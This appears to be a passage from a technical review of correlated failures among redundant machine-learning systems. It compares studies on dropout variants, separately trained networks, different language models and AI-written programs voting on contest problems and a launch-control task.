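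Bad instructions, as well as shared difficulty, can make models fail together. In another of Zinner's experiments, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent. The test used an extreme case, so it does not show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. When a system sends one prompt to all its versions, any bad instruction in it reaches every version, whether the versions are dropout variants or models from different companies.

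### Predicting which models fail together

If company names are a poor guide, an engineer needs some other way to choose models that differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one in how models write. They had no access to the models' training or internal workings. Instead they collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much the responses of two models had in common by compressing them:

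distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together. If the texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing the longer one alone, so the distance is small. Two models can also differ because one uses some characters more often than the other. To remove this effect, the researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the responses and kept only the part of the distance that the scrambled copies did not explain.

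They then tested the 38 models on ten unrelated sets of questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, compared with chance. Their estimate of chance accounted for how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer. On all ten sets, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning.

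The effect is consistent, but too weak to identify a safe pair. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between pairs. Among the 20 per cent of pairs with the most similar writing, the score for shared wrong answers was 0.167, where zero is the level expected by chance. Among the 20 per cent with the least similar writing, it was 0.086, about half as high but still above chance. The score hardly varied with similarity in meaning, at 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

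Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a vote. An engineer with no labelled questions could use the method as a first filter, since it needs only the models' ordinary responses. Nobody has applied it to dropout variants, although it would work on any that produce text.

### Programs written by AI

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested 12 language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The study removed the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then tested the rest on about 30 further inputs per problem.

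The researchers compared the number of tests that both programs in a pair failed with the number expected if one program's failures were spread at random over the tests. On ordinary inputs, the overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations above the expected number, and about two-thirds of pairs overlapped significantly. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the overlap averaged 3.4 standard deviations above the expected number.

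Voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 per cent for one program to 90 per cent for three and 91 per cent for five. These gains are less than half of what independent failures would have allowed. The table shows how much of the possible gain voting achieved with three programs, depending on what differed between them.

| Feature | All three the same | At least two different |
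|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference and changing the prompt made very little, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. All 12 models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with further attempts of their own. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98 per cent of the problems alone and 97 per cent in its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini.

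The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying mistake, even though the group's 16 different failure patterns suggested diversity. These programs relied on the overall dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how its cells were arranged. The study did not include the largest models of its time, and its contest problems are much smaller than real software. Contest specifications are also unusually clear, so programs for real projects might share even more mistakes.

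*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* tested larger programs by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment on the missile-launch task. The researchers combined five coding agents (systems that let a language model write, run and correct code) with 23 models and three programming languages. This gave 69 programs, of which 48 passed the original entrance test of 200 cases. Those 48 then each ran on the same million random cases.

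Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. The others failed together far more often than independence would predict, with two or more failing on 429 cases instead of about 115. Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

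Using a different language or a different agent did not prevent this mistake. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55 per cent of pairs written in different languages failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 63 per cent of pairs written in the same language. The figures were 55 per cent for pairs written by different agents and 65 per cent for pairs written by the same agent.

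Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 cases, and the average group of three failed on 131, about a third as many. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 cases. Voting helped Knight and Leveson's human-written programs much more, cutting their failures by a factor of more than 15.

The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. A group of three fails on those cases if at least two of its members come from the 18, which is true of 31 per cent of groups. Larger groups would do better because the 18 are a minority. Groups of nine would average about 80 failures, and a vote among all 48 programs would get all 419 cases right.

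### Ranking the methods

The table groups the comparable failure correlations by study, because comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. The figure for AI-written programs is calculated from the pattern across 18 programs and 419 cases.

| Study and task | How the versions differ | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Random dropout masks on one network | 0.71 and 0.78 |
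| | Random disjoint masks, trained separately | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| | Separate training of one design | 0.58 and 0.65 |
| Gottschalk and colleagues, letters and CIFAR-10 | Separate training on the same data | 0.71 and 0.73–0.74 |
| | Separate training on different halves of the data | 0.58 and 0.66 |
| Chen, language-model questions | Repeated answers from one model | 0.80 |
| | Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 |
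| *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, launch task | Different agents, models or programming languages | about 0.15 |
| Knight and Leveson, launch task | Different human programmers | about 0.02 |

Drawing versions at random from one trained model gives the highest correlation between failures in both studies that include it. Separate training reduces the correlation somewhat, and disjoint masks reduce it nearly as much. Training on different data reduces it further but lowers accuracy somewhat. For language models, switching to a different model of similar quality gives the largest reduction in the table. On the launch task, programs written by humans shared fewer failures than those written by AI systems, although the AI-written programs failed less often on average.

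The order is less certain across studies. On CIFAR-10, two separately trained networks had a correlation of about 0.58 in Zhang and colleagues' data and more than 0.73 in Gottschalk and colleagues'. The latter is higher than Zhang and colleagues' figure for dropout. The studies differed in their networks, training and accuracy. Almost any method will produce high correlations on a task with many easy inputs and a few very hard ones. The table doesn't show that AI-written programs are more diverse than language models answering questions, since the tasks have little in common.

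The table omits some of the most relevant methods. Rosales and colleagues measured disagreement between different image designs but did not publish failure correlations, so the benefit of mixing designs is still unknown by that measure. The language-model studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tieman and Markou counted identical wrong answers, while Zinner's −0.018 excludes the effect of difficulty. Even figures that are both called correlations may not be comparable. For the same MATH-500 results, Chen reports an average of 0.53 by the ordinary calculation and 0.78 by one that assumes each right or wrong answer reflects an underlying continuous scale of performance.

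The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is also a poor basis for ranking. When a randomly chosen AI-written launch program failed, another had about a 15 per cent chance of failing on the same case, compared with about 2 per cent for the human programs. Yet the AI-written programs had the better ratio, about 4 compared with 10, because one of them failed on more than 10,000 cases and this raised the number of joint failures expected by chance.

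No published study has tested dropout variants, separately trained networks and networks of different designs on one task with a majority vote and reported the failures input by input. The defenders are right that every method in the table falls short of independence, but their argument is weakened by the one study that compares dropout directly with separate training, where dropout has the higher correlation on both sets of images. Dropout variants do have one advantage over a mixture of models. They are about equally accurate, so a vote is less likely to suffer from a weak member.
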